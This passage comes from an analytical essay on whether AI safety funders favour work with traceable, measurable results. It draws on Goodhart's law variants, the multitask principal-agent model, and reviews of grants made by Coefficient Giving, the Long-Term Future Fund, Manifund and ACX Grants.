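where $r$ is still the reliability of the score. A low capture rate reduces reliability too, because the same amount of random error then obscures a weaker signal. For example, if true values have a standard deviation of 5 and the errors one of 2.5, reliability is 0.8 when evaluators capture everything and only 0.14 when they capture 20 per cent.

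A training programme that scores 2 with a capture rate of 20 per cent has done as well as expected, so the formula gives 10. An evaluator who allows for noise but forgets the capture rate will calculate 10 + 0.8(2 − 10) = 3.6 if reliability, $r$, is 0.8. If 3.6 becomes the prior for the next round of reviews, the error will grow. After $n$ rounds in which training programmes score 2 on average, the prior mean is $2+8(1-r)^n$.

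| Rounds of review | Prior mean if reliability is 0.8 | Prior mean if reliability is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The programmes are worth 10 throughout. Low reliability slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because each round moves the prior towards the biased score and no round moves it back. Once the prior reaches 2, a new programme that shows no effect gets an estimate of 1.6 when reliability is 0.2, whereas before the first round it would have got 8. By then the scores also match the evaluator's expectations, so the evaluator sees no sign of a problem.

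Some evaluators could reach this point in a single step. In educational testing, the mean in Kelley's formula is the average of the observed scores, as Brennan and Lee explain in *Correcting for Bias* (2006). That works if errors on a test cancel out across pupils. A funder who took the same approach with training programmes would start from a prior of 2. Pooling them with an equal number of policy projects would raise the prior to 5, still half the true value. To correct this, the evaluator needs evidence that doesn't come from the scores, such as a comparison of people who took a course with similar people who didn't.

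### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law applies when a funder uses these inaccurate scores to choose what to fund. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a "regulator" who wants to maximise a goal, $G$, but can see only a proxy, $M$, and accepts whatever scores above a cutoff. The proxy may be several steps from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the example of citation counts, a proxy for the impact of scientific work, which is itself a proxy for something else. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the link between $M$ and $G$ can break.

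The simplest variant is regressional Goodhart, in which $M = G$ + random noise. Grants with the highest scores tend to be lucky as well as good. If the average grant is worth 10 and reliability is 0.36, a grant that scores 27 is worth about 16 on average. This happens even when grantees are honest. Manheim and Garrabrant say it can't be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Both are right. The shrinkage formula lowers the funder's expectation from 27 to 16, but it can't identify the better grants whose scores were lowered by bad luck.

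Regressional Goodhart is no reason to stop choosing grants by score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases by what happens as the cutoff score rises. In a "weak" case the proxy and the goal stop being correlated, and in a "strong" case the goal falls to its minimum. With normally distributed noise neither happens, and a higher cutoff keeps selecting better grants on average. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also questions whether the original law was about anything like regressional Goodhart.

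Legibility bias fits a worse version of the same problem, which Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause. The proxy is $M = G + X$ + noise, where $X$ is something the regulator has overlooked. If $X$ is how traceable a project's effects are, a funder who selects high scores selects for traceability as well as value, even if no grantee has done anything wrong.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works over the usual range and fails beyond it. In the simplest model, $G = M + x$ when $M$ is below some threshold, and $G = M + y$ above it. Suppose that among ordinary fellowships, those that place more fellows in AI safety jobs also teach better. A funder then picks a fellowship with a 98 per cent success rate, which turns out to admit only people who already have job offers. The organisers may have been open about this and had good reasons for it. Manheim argues in *Non-Adversarial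 Goodhart and AI Risks* that such mistakes should be avoidable. A funder could, for example, look more closely at any score far above those of earlier grants.

Causal Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene, and it can occur even if the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly. In one version, the goal affects an intermediate factor, which affects the proxy. If the regulator sets that factor directly, the goal and the proxy become independent. For example, researchers with useful results may be more likely to write plain-language summaries, which lead to press coverage. A funder notices that useful projects get more coverage and pays a writer to summarise every project. The grantees only cooperate, but the funder's intervention raises coverage without making the research more useful, so coverage no longer helps the funder tell good projects from bad ones.

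Only adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different aims. In the version named after the cobra effect, the regulator rewards the agent for raising a proxy, $M$, so the agent's goal changes from $G_A$ to $G_A + M$. The agent then finds some other factor, $Y$, that raises $M$ without advancing the regulator's goal. If a funder renews fellowships according to how many graduates find jobs in AI safety, an organiser could game the score by hiring her own graduates as teaching assistants for three months. But grantees can also make a measure less reliable without deceiving anyone, by choosing projects they expect to score well.

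The second party can be someone other than the grantee who receives no reward from the funder. Manheim and Garrabrant also model an agent who knows which proxy the regulator will use and acts first. The regulator's proxy is $M_R = G_R + X$, and the agent favours options with a high $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, so the options that look best to the regulator also serve the agent. Suppose an AI company knows that a foundation scores advocacy groups by the number of public safety commitments they win. The company could offer several that sound impressive but involve no sacrifice. The advocates might sincerely believe they had won something, and would report it to the foundation.

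## How rewarding scored results changes the work people choose

A fellowship organiser who needs a good score to keep her funding can, without gaming the score, spend more of her week on things the funder counts, such as placing graduates in jobs, and less on things it doesn't, such as long arguments with fellows about which problems matter. The third premise of the case against scoring is that scores redirect effort as well as money, and this is how they would redirect effort. Economists have a well-developed theory of why it happens, but direct evidence is more limited, and the best of it comes from outside AI safety.

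### The multitask model

Economists used to model incentive pay for workers with a single task. In those models, paying for results gets more work done, and the main drawback is that the worker's income depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

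In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort $t_1$ into a task that her employer can measure and $t_2$ into one that the employer can't. This produces a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$ for the employer, at a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$ to the worker. The employer sees only a noisy measure of the first task, $x=t_1+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Her pay is $\alpha x+\beta$, so $\beta$ is a fixed wage and $\alpha$ is the strength of the reward. She dislikes risk, to a degree $r$. The best reward maximises what the two of them gain together,

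$$B(t_1,t_2)-C(t_1,t_2)-\tfrac{1}{2}r\alpha^2\sigma^2$$

where the last term is the cost to her of having an unpredictable income. The fixed wage drops out because it only divides the gain between them.

The employer can't dictate her effort, however. She works on the measured task until a little more would cost her as much as it pays, and on the unmeasured task only for as long as she is happy to do it unpaid. Allowing for this, the best reward is

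$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of slightly more effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly extra effort on each task gets harder as she does more of it, and $C_{12}$ measures how much harder extra effort on one task gets as she does more of the other.

If the tasks compete for her time, $C_{12}$ is positive, and each extra unit of measured work displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of unmeasured work. The formula subtracts the value of that lost work from the reward. Suppose extra effort is worth 10 per unit on either task, and each unit of measured work displaces 0.6 units of unmeasured work. Even with a perfect measure, the best reward is 10 − 6 = 4. For example, a funder that can't measure mentoring still has a reason to reward published papers weakly, even if it gets better at measuring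 them.

The best reward for measured work can also be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it, and is willing to do a certain amount for a fixed wage. On that wage, she will divide her effort as her employer wishes. But if the employer offers any reward for the measured task, she will put all her effort into it. A fixed wage is therefore best if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They suggest this is why contracts for home renovation rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Homeowners can't easily measure care or helpful advice, and a bonus for speed would draw effort away from both. Commercial builders' clients are better able to specify and check quality, and they often do offer such bonuses.

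### Dividing ten units of effort

To see how much a reward might reduce the total value of someone's work, suppose they have 10 units of effort and spend $a$ units on a scored task and $b$ on an unscored one, for a total value of $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$. The square roots mean that the first units spent on a task achieve more than later ones.

| Effort on scored task | Effort on unscored task | Value the funder sees | Total value | Loss compared with an even split |
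|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | none |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 | 5% |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 11% |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 29% |

If the person abandons the unscored task, the funder sees a 41 per cent improvement while total value falls by 29 per cent. Small shifts towards the scored task do little harm, though, because almost two-thirds of the loss comes from giving up the last unit of effort on the unscored task.

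How far people shift towards scored work depends on how much they care about the unscored work. Suppose a researcher cares about the total value of her work, $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, but also gets a reward worth $k$ times the scored part, $\sqrt{a}$. She then maximises $(1+k)\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, which means dividing her effort between scored and unscored work in the ratio $(1+k)^2$ to 1. If $k$ is 1, the split is 8 to 2, and total value is only 5 per cent below its maximum. Many people in AI safety took their jobs because they care about the outcome, so this probably describes them better than the model of a worker who doesn't mind what she does. But a researcher whose salary depends on the next grant may have to do more scored work than she would choose to.

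A reward might also make people work harder overall. But if a person puts all her effort into the scored task, she needs 20 units to reach the 4.47 that 10 units achieve when split evenly. The reward would have to double her effort to produce the same result, even ignoring the burden of the extra work.

This conclusion assumes that the tasks compete, and it can reverse if they help each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, $C_{12}$ is then negative, which makes the best reward stronger. The conclusion also reverses in the example if each unit of scored work also does half a unit of the unscored task. An even split then gives $\sqrt{5}+\sqrt{7.5}$, or 4.97, while putting everything into the scored task gives $\sqrt{10}+\sqrt{5}$, or 5.40. The reward that lowered the total by 29 per cent before now raises it by 9 per cent.

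Both cases are plausible in AI safety. A researcher who has to explain her results to outsiders may discover that the results don't hold up, which is good for the research. But advising a junior colleague takes time she could spend on a paper.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. Work in AI safety is already partly divided this way, since some organisations mainly train people and others mainly publish research. Scoring would therefore have more effect on which organisations people join or start than on how they spend their time at work.

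Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when individual performance was hard to measure. They also point to fast-food chains, where franchise owners kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. These patterns in how firms choose to pay people fit the model, but they don't show anyone moving effort from one task to another.

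### Research with more time and freedom

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared American biomedical scientists working under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, tolerated early failure, rewarded long-term success and left its scientists free to change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, had shorter review cycles and deliverables defined in advance, and the NIH showed little tolerance for failed projects at renewal.

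The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who did not have HHMI's support. Azoulay and his colleagues compared how the two groups' work changed over time, giving more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent of papers by 96 per cent. The HHMI scientists also moved into newer lines of research.

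They also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their least-cited work from before their appointment. Azoulay and his colleagues see this as a sign that HHMI had encouraged risk-taking and hadn't merely picked people who were about to succeed anyway. That reading seems too generous to me, because they also published 39 per cent more papers overall, so their failure rate per paper was roughly the same.

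 The increase in highly cited papers is harder to explain this way, because it far exceeds the increase in papers.

The comparison has other weaknesses. HHMI chose its scientists for their promise, so they may have differed from the comparison group in ways that the data don't record and weighting can't correct. HHMI also funded them generously, so money may explain some of the gain. And because HHMI still reviewed its scientists' results, the study supports slower and more forgiving scoring, not abandoning scores. Still, it suggests that the terms of a grant can change what good scientists choose to work on.

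### Impact case studies and foreign aid

British universities must show how their research has affected the world outside academia to earn part of their public research funding. They submit case studies of this impact to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic national assessment, where expert panels grade them. Impact counted for 20 per cent of the overall result in 2014 and 25 per cent in 2021.

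*Research impact in the community-based health sciences* (Greenhalgh and Fahy, 2015) analysed all 162 case studies that universities submitted to one health panel in 2014. Most presented their impact as the direct result of a piece of research, often a clinical trial. In 122, the researchers claimed to have influenced a guideline, in 88 to have changed policy, and in only 25 to have reduced deaths. Just one described researchers and the people affected producing the impact together, even though earlier studies had found that research's influence is often indirect.

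This is good evidence that a scoring system attracts reports of traceable effects, but much weaker evidence that scientists changed their research. Universities chose which cases to submit, and would have picked those they could document. The rules also allowed research dating back to 1993, long before anyone planned to grade impact, so much of the work can't have been a response to the REF. In 40 of the cases, the researchers described no active effort to have an impact.

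Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development from 2001 to 2006, believes that measurement changed the work itself in foreign aid. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), he argued that auditors and budget officials had pushed the agency towards programmes with countable results. Staff can count vaccinations within a year, whereas building a competent ministry may take decades and leave little to count along the way. He thought the easiest programmes to measure were the least likely to transform a country. Vaccinations still save lives, whether or not they transform a country. Natsios was a practitioner who had clashed with those officials, and his argument is not a controlled comparison, but he had an unusually good view of how staff responded to the demands for numbers.

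### Paying for impact afterwards

Most grants pay for work that hasn't happened yet, but some people in AI safety want to tie funding more closely to judged results. Under retroactive funding, a philanthropist promises to pay later for projects that turn out well, and investors cover the costs in the meantime in return for a share of the payment. An impact certificate is a contract that records who owns which share of a project's impact, so a later buyer knows whom to pay.

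Rewarding results has an advantage, because judging a finished project is easier than predicting how it will go. If one in five projects succeeds and each costs $10,000, investors need about $50,000 per success to break even, and the philanthropist never has to study the other four. But the philanthropist then pays according to the score. Suppose a policy project and a training course each cost $20,000 and produce $50,000 of value. If the score captures 80 per cent of the value of policy work and 20 per cent of the value of training, as assumed earlier, the policy project will sell for $40,000 and the course for $10,000. An investor who foresees this will back only the policy project, even if she knows the course is just as good.

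The experiments so far have been small. Manifund ran an impact market for the 2024 round of ACX Grants, which is associated with the blog Astral Codex Ten, and four philanthropic funders expressed interest in paying for successes, according to *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024*. Someone who invested $100 in a project that won a prize worth twice its original valuation would get $200, but could only donate it. This weakens the reward, since investors can't get richer by guessing what the judges will like. In *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a donor who had given about $40,000 in a year announced a plan to sell the impact of those donations in two or three years, once it was clearer which had produced something valuable. The donor announced the plan early to tie their current decisions more closely to what future buyers would pay for.

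Retroactive payment can also reward recklessness. Suppose a project is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 300 units of harm, so on average it does 100 units of harm. Its certificate will be worth 100 if things go well and nothing if they go badly, because nobody can make the investors pay for the damage. The certificate is therefore worth 50 on average, and the project looks attractive to investors. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* describes this risk and credits Ryan Carey as probably the first to point it out. The post doesn't extend the warning to simply agreeing how to divide credit among a project's contributors, which it supports.

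### Small changes or a change of direction

Dawn Drescher's *AI Safety Impact Markets* (1 October 2023) introduced a platform that scored donors by the success of the projects they had backed. Donors earned more points for giving early, giving a lot and choosing projects that evaluators later rated highly. Other donors could follow the top scorers, who would also help evaluate projects in a later phase. If the first evaluators undervalued training, donors who had backed it would rank low and have less say in later evaluations.

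An alignment researcher objected in the comments that looking for early, reliable evidence of impact is different from looking for impact. The researcher thought that most funding systems already encourage incremental research with an obvious product, and that another such system could discourage people from trying riskier, more important work. The researcher had started out self-funded, received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and then worked with MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers.

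Drescher replied that the platform's evaluations were about as good as existing ones and could cover more projects. Even the best-informed funders rely on visible track records. If someone is good at mentioning the right people and topics to others at conferences, neither that person nor any funder will ever know. Drescher also thought that people who didn't get money through the platform would mostly leave AI safety rather than do something better within it. Those who wanted higher scores would make small, easy changes, such as surveying participants or recording talks, without changing direction.

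The critic doubted that low-effort changes could help the most important projects. Novel research is hard to explain because it goes beyond what people understand. The critic thought that even two weeks of careful analysis per project by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, wouldn't identify it reliably. Hindsight helps a little, but evaluators would mostly be "measuring our guesses against our guesses". Another commenter on *AI Safety Impact Markets* suggested scoring projects on several metrics to reflect different goals, but conceded that this wouldn't solve the critic's problem.

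The two sides may be describing different projects. In the earlier example, an organiser who spends one of her five unscored units of effort on surveys and recordings loses only 0.5 per cent of total value, and the surveys might even improve her course. A theorist with a half-formed idea can't use a survey to show that it is right, so she can only accept a low score or work on something else. The critic was also worried only about technical research, and expected evaluators to do reasonably well with campaigns for a pause in AI development. One of the platform's biggest donors was looking for such campaigns, though their effects on the public are hard to trace.

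Drescher's experience doesn't show what would happen if large sums were at stake. Thirty-eight donors with combined budgets of $391,000 had expressed interest in using the platform. Drescher guessed that perhaps a tenth of that would materialise, which comes to less than $1,000 for each of about 50 projects. Many project leaders wouldn't spend more than five minutes on a listing for that amount, let alone abandon a research agenda. Drescher and goblin write in *GiveWiki and the Markets of Impact* that interest passed $450,000 later that month and that the platform became GiveWiki, but those sums are still tiny compared with a grant that pays a whole team's salaries.

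The critic agreed that the platform would probably do good while it was small, but worried mainly about what it might become. Drescher accepted that a platform thousands of times larger would need more care, but expected its mistakes to be reversible, because people who noticed that a valuable kind of work was underfunded could design a new standard for judging it. The critic replied that nobody has yet thought of some of the most valuable work, so nobody would notice that it was missing.

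## Whether AI safety funders favour traceable work

Drescher's platform never handled enough money to change the direction of the field. Coefficient Giving does, and its staff could favour traceable work without a scoring platform by preferring projects whose results they can point to. Its published methods and those of other funders, along with a few reviews of past grants, suggest that visible results count in a project's favour. But funders' spending doesn't fit a simple preference for policy wins.

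### What Coefficient Giving looks for

*Hits-Based Giving* explains why Coefficient Giving funds projects that will probably fail. The funder would be equally happy with a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000, because both prevent 500 on average. It expects a few great successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does. A funder with this attitude should be more patient than most with work that produces no visible results for several years.

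But the staff also try to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs", and they turn a project down if they aren't sure what success would look like. A fellowship organiser can meet these conditions by saying how many fellows she will train, even if nobody traces what the fellows go on to do. People who can't yet say what they will produce have a harder time meeting them.

Two other habits may also favour traceable work, though less directly. The staff look for people with strong track records, because they have consistently found that past performance predicts future results. They also forecast each grant's chance of success and check the forecasts later. They can only check forecasts about outcomes that somebody can observe, so they probably learn more from a grant to get a bill passed than from one to change how officials think.

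The page draws on an article that the organisation published in 2016 under its old name, Open Philanthropy. That article described legibility bias without using the term. Its author feared that staff, thinking ahead to the public write-up, would shy away from grants whose case relied on diffuse, hard-to-summarise information. Open Philanthropy therefore tried to have some staff decide on grants and others explain them publicly afterwards. The article also predicted that many of the biggest successes would come from changing social norms or the opinions of important decision-makers. The current page is much shorter and contains neither the warning nor the prediction.

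The examples have changed too. In 2016 the author illustrated philanthropic success with the Green Revolution in agriculture, the contraceptive pill and the American conservative legal movement. Steven Teles, whose doubts about crediting advocates for laws came up earlier, had argued in a book that the movement's funders changed how the legal profession works and raised the intellectual standing of conservatism. Coefficient Giving's staff kept the Green Revolution and the pill but replaced the legal movement, a diffuse success, with the polio vaccine, which has a named inventor and is a product. They may have had other reasons for the swap, though. Coefficient Giving is now looking for outside donors, and some might dislike seeing a political movement held up as a model.

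The successes that Coefficient Giving's staff claim for their grants are all easy to verify. David Baker, whose protein design laboratory they funded, won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Campaigners for more housing won zoning reforms in California and New York City. Animal welfare groups persuaded more than 2,700 companies to commit to cage-free eggs. None of these examples comes from AI safety, although it is one of the areas where Coefficient Giving spends most. The housing grants began as an attempt to build a movement, but the staff's evidence that the movement worked is the zoning reforms.

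People who write a public page about their methods tend to choose examples that strangers can understand, so the list is better evidence of what the staff think will persuade readers than of how they choose grants.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

Reviews of past grants show more closely how evaluators treat missing evidence. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere rated 23 grants that were at least two years old. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two online forums, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. He left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

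| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

The grants with very little information were larger than the rest, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000, so the way an evaluator treats them greatly affects the result. The share of money that went to projects that met or exceeded expectations is 41 per cent if these grants are all counted as failures, 63 per cent if they are left out, and 76 per cent if they are all counted as successes.

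Sempere gave these grants their own category, which is the right way to record missing evidence. But his summary gives a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which makes sense only if these grants count as failures. He also admits that he was at first inclined to treat a lack of information online as a sign of failure. He changed his mind after following up on some of the grants and finding that they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. This is the clearest evidence from AI safety for the second premise, that evaluators score effects they can't trace as small or absent. It also shows that evaluators can correct this mistake with a few emails.

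Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, to spare the other grantees embarrassment. One was of Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the two years after it averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. He thought the grant's value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society. He couldn't measure this, but he still rated the grant "more successful than expected".

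The other grant was $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the money had kept the centre going until 2020, and that it now ran 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier and rated it "as successful as expected". He couldn't see whether anyone had gone on to do useful work as a result of either grant. The project with the impressive count got the higher rating, but two grants are far too few to establish a pattern.

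One of the fund's managers wrote in an online discussion that they had later commissioned retrospective evaluations themselves but were unhappy with the results. The manager did not explain what was wrong. A critic in the discussion had complained about independent researchers whose grants had led to no published papers. The manager asked for the list to compare it with the fund's internal progress reports, and thought a large mismatch might mean the managers should explain better why they valued those grants. Outsiders never got to make that comparison. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the managers published no narrative reports on their grants after one covering the period to March 2024.

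### Regrants and ACX Grants

*What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), Manifund's review of its own regrants, covers only six grants, three that Richardson liked and three that he thought suited the programme less well. He gives his reasoning for each but calls his judgements "low-confidence".

Richardson's favourites included $143,200 for a team, later named Timaeus, that studies how sudden changes during training create structure inside neural networks. He cites the team's papers, a conference, talks at three AI companies and a later $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he cites a rise in subscribers from 26,000 to 51,000. He was slightly disappointed that a survey of AI safety research got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's edition. All of these measure output or attention, and they don't show whether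 any researcher or official made a better decision.

But Richardson considered more than the counts. He thought the purpose of the Timaeus grant was to find out whether the approach was worth pursuing, not to produce major papers, and he gave the regrantors credit for helping the team start months sooner. He would have approved the survey even if he had known how few upvotes it would get.

He was less enthusiastic about $200,000 for Epoch AI to pilot a new benchmark, partly because the proposal was confidential and contained very little information. He also worried that the benchmark could help AI companies make their systems more capable, and he couldn't rule this out without the details. This gave him more reason for caution than if the project could at worst achieve nothing. In that case, marking it down for missing information could be legibility bias, since a secret project can be as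 valuable as a public one.

*ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, covers 73 grants totalling about $3 million, only some of them for AI safety. Alexander relied mainly on what grantees told him, and 17 of them sent no update. He found a website or a new job for some of those 17, but could find no trace of two others.

Lobbying and advocacy groups impressed Alexander most. One of them, Good Ancestors, had given evidence about AI safety to the Australian Senate. He credited it with getting the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, work with several organisations concerned with existential risks and possibly extend tax deductions to more charities. He thought these achievements together justified a substantial part of the whole programme's cost. He was most ambivalent about the science grants. Many of the scientists had published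 papers, but he couldn't tell whether anything useful had changed as a result.

Alexander suspected his ranking might be misleading. Lobbyists may be better than scientists at making themselves sound successful, and politicians are good at making people feel heard without changing policy. Other grantmakers had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might have been doing harm by drawing attention away from better ones.

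Alexander's list of what grantees had already accomplished still leans clearly towards traceable work. It includes better conditions for 30 million fish, thousands of jobs in Rwanda and elsewhere, and a new voting system in Seattle. The Seattle grantee had campaigned for a different system. The city council put a rival proposal on the ballot, three of its members said they hoped neither would pass, and the rival won narrowly. Earlier in the review, Alexander wondered whether the grant was a success at all, but the result was a public vote, and he included it in the list.

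Of two people the programme helped into AI safety, one now leads research at a university and the other runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. Alexander acknowledges that his lists probably underestimate success because some projects have paid off in ways that are vague and hard to measure, but he had no corrected figure.

### Where the money goes

If evaluators tend to miss diffuse effects and funders follow the evaluations, then work with diffuse effects should be short of money. The available figures make this hard to check. The November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts expected giving in 2026 at about $1.85 billion across the funders it lists, up from roughly $570 million in 2025, with some double counting. The estimates are rough and change between editions. The current $200 million estimate for Longview, for example, is a target from hiring materials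 that the organisation has since taken down. The totals are also broken down by funder rather than by type of work. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 combines research with fieldbuilding and doesn't cover policy work.

Sorting the grants in Coefficient Giving's public database wouldn't help much either, because at least $240 million in grants are missing from it, according to the bulletin. That is about as much as the organisation's main AI fund lists for 2026 so far. The table shows the missing grants and, for comparison, a large grant for training.

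| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | In the public database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | Alignment research | No |
| Redwood Research | over $70M over two years | Technical research, including AI control | No |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10M | Bringing mathematicians into AI safety | No |
| BlueDot Impact | $25.6M over three years | General support for a training organisation | Not stated |

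The very largest grants went to research, but training has also received substantial funding. BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised $71 million in total. Coefficient Giving also has an open call for mentorship programmes, events, local groups, coworking spaces and media. Nearly all of these have diffuse effects, so Coefficient Giving does not limit its funding to work whose effects it can trace.

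Smaller donors support such work too. Four regrantors gave a total of $135,000 through Manifund to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and an events venue in Berkeley. One hoped for more AI safety events and better public discussion. Another gave partly because she thought Lightcone had a harder time getting money from "the usual suspects". This could mean that bigger funders undervalue diffuse work, but they also avoid some groups to protect their reputations. Manifund (2025) cites this caution as a reason for its regranting programme, and prefers to back people with "less funding and less visibility" than established organisations.

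### The shortage of advocates

A funder who wanted traceable wins would presumably spend heavily on lobbying, because a bill has a number, a text and a vote. In a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, the former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, complained that funders spent little on lobbying. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought the field already had a dozen good policy ideas but almost nobody to turn them into legislation and argue for them in Congress.

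This is evidence against a bias towards laws, but not against every kind of legibility bias. Funders can see a policy paper whether or not anyone in government reads it, while much of a lobbyist's best work happens in private conversations. Funders will therefore lean towards research if they want to see outputs, but may lean towards lobbying if they want to see impact.

The Center's former head had a different explanation. He counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the big funders' AI safety teams, and thought these teams understood research better than advocacy and were more comfortable funding it. Practical obstacles also matter. Donors to American lobbying groups get less favourable tax treatment, which Open Philanthropy mentioned when it turned the Center down. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said they closed the fund partly because of institutional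 friction over policy-adjacent grants.

He was not a neutral observer, since his group had closed for lack of money after every large funder he approached rejected him. But some grantmakers have since reached similar conclusions. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that the field has built real capacity but lacks the political infrastructure to protect and use it. It recently gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that is expanding its communications work.

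The rejections he received are more useful evidence than his ratios. Open Philanthropy's staff praised the Center's policy ideas but judged that its lobbying record was not strong enough. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund thought that other organisations had done more to bring about "counterfactual policy changes", but didn't name them. These funders therefore appear to have wanted traceable wins from lobbyists while spending more on researchers, few of whom could have shown that their work changed a policy. A demand for traceable results may have worked against advocacy here, because funders applied it to lobbyists but mostly not to researchers.

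### Counting people in training programmes

Legibility bias could still affect funding for training if funders choose between programmes by counting participants. Organisers do advertise such counts. In its funding announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI promises fellowships and internships for more than 20 people a year. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new organisations, reports 200 career transitions, 30 new organisations and companies, and $500 million in follow-on funding, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Announcements are unlikely to report the changes in judgement that mentors hope to see in their fellows.

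BlueDot's grants show how misleading it could be to score a grantmaker by the number of grants it makes. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,181 small, rapid grants worth $3.5 million and 95 career transition grants worth $5.65 million, or about 340 rapid grants per $1 million compared with 17 career grants. A funder who used that score would rate the rapid grants as 20 times as cost-effective. But the average rapid grant, about $3,000, might pay for someone's travel to a conference, whereas the average career grant, about $60,000, might let an engineer leave her job and work on AI safety for most of a year. BlueDot's staff gave more money to the career grants, so they evidently don't use that score.

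Good numbers don't guarantee funding, either. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, had published its impact metrics when Alexander wrote his ACX review, but he noticed that it seemed to need money urgently. Its leaders complained of limited engagement from Open Philanthropy. It is unclear whether the large funders held back because they distrusted the numbers, weighed them against something else or lacked the time to look at them.

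### New donors and AI company staff

Many of the next large donors will be people who have made money at AI companies. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a general expectation that "a lot of Anthropic and OpenAI money" will soon flow into AI safety. Manifund's staff want AI company employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets, because many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies and had good "taste" but not enough money. People who work with AI systems every day can judge a proposal on its content, so they may rely less than other wealthy donors on counts of past outputs.

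One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worries that donors who work at AI companies will favour organisations whose work suits their employers, such as groups that design voluntary safety tests, over those that want to halt development. A company can adopt a test and credit its designers, so grants to these groups would look like a preference for traceable work even if the donors did not care about traceability.

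Other new funding follows no single pattern. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting inspections between leading AI companies, which rewards a specific event that anyone can verify. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has committed €50 million to a fund that backs people rather than predefined projects. The OpenAI Foundation concentrates on problems that outsiders can easily understand, including biological threats, cyberattacks and harm to young people. But as of 1 November it had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June, so outsiders can't judge whether it favours countable results.

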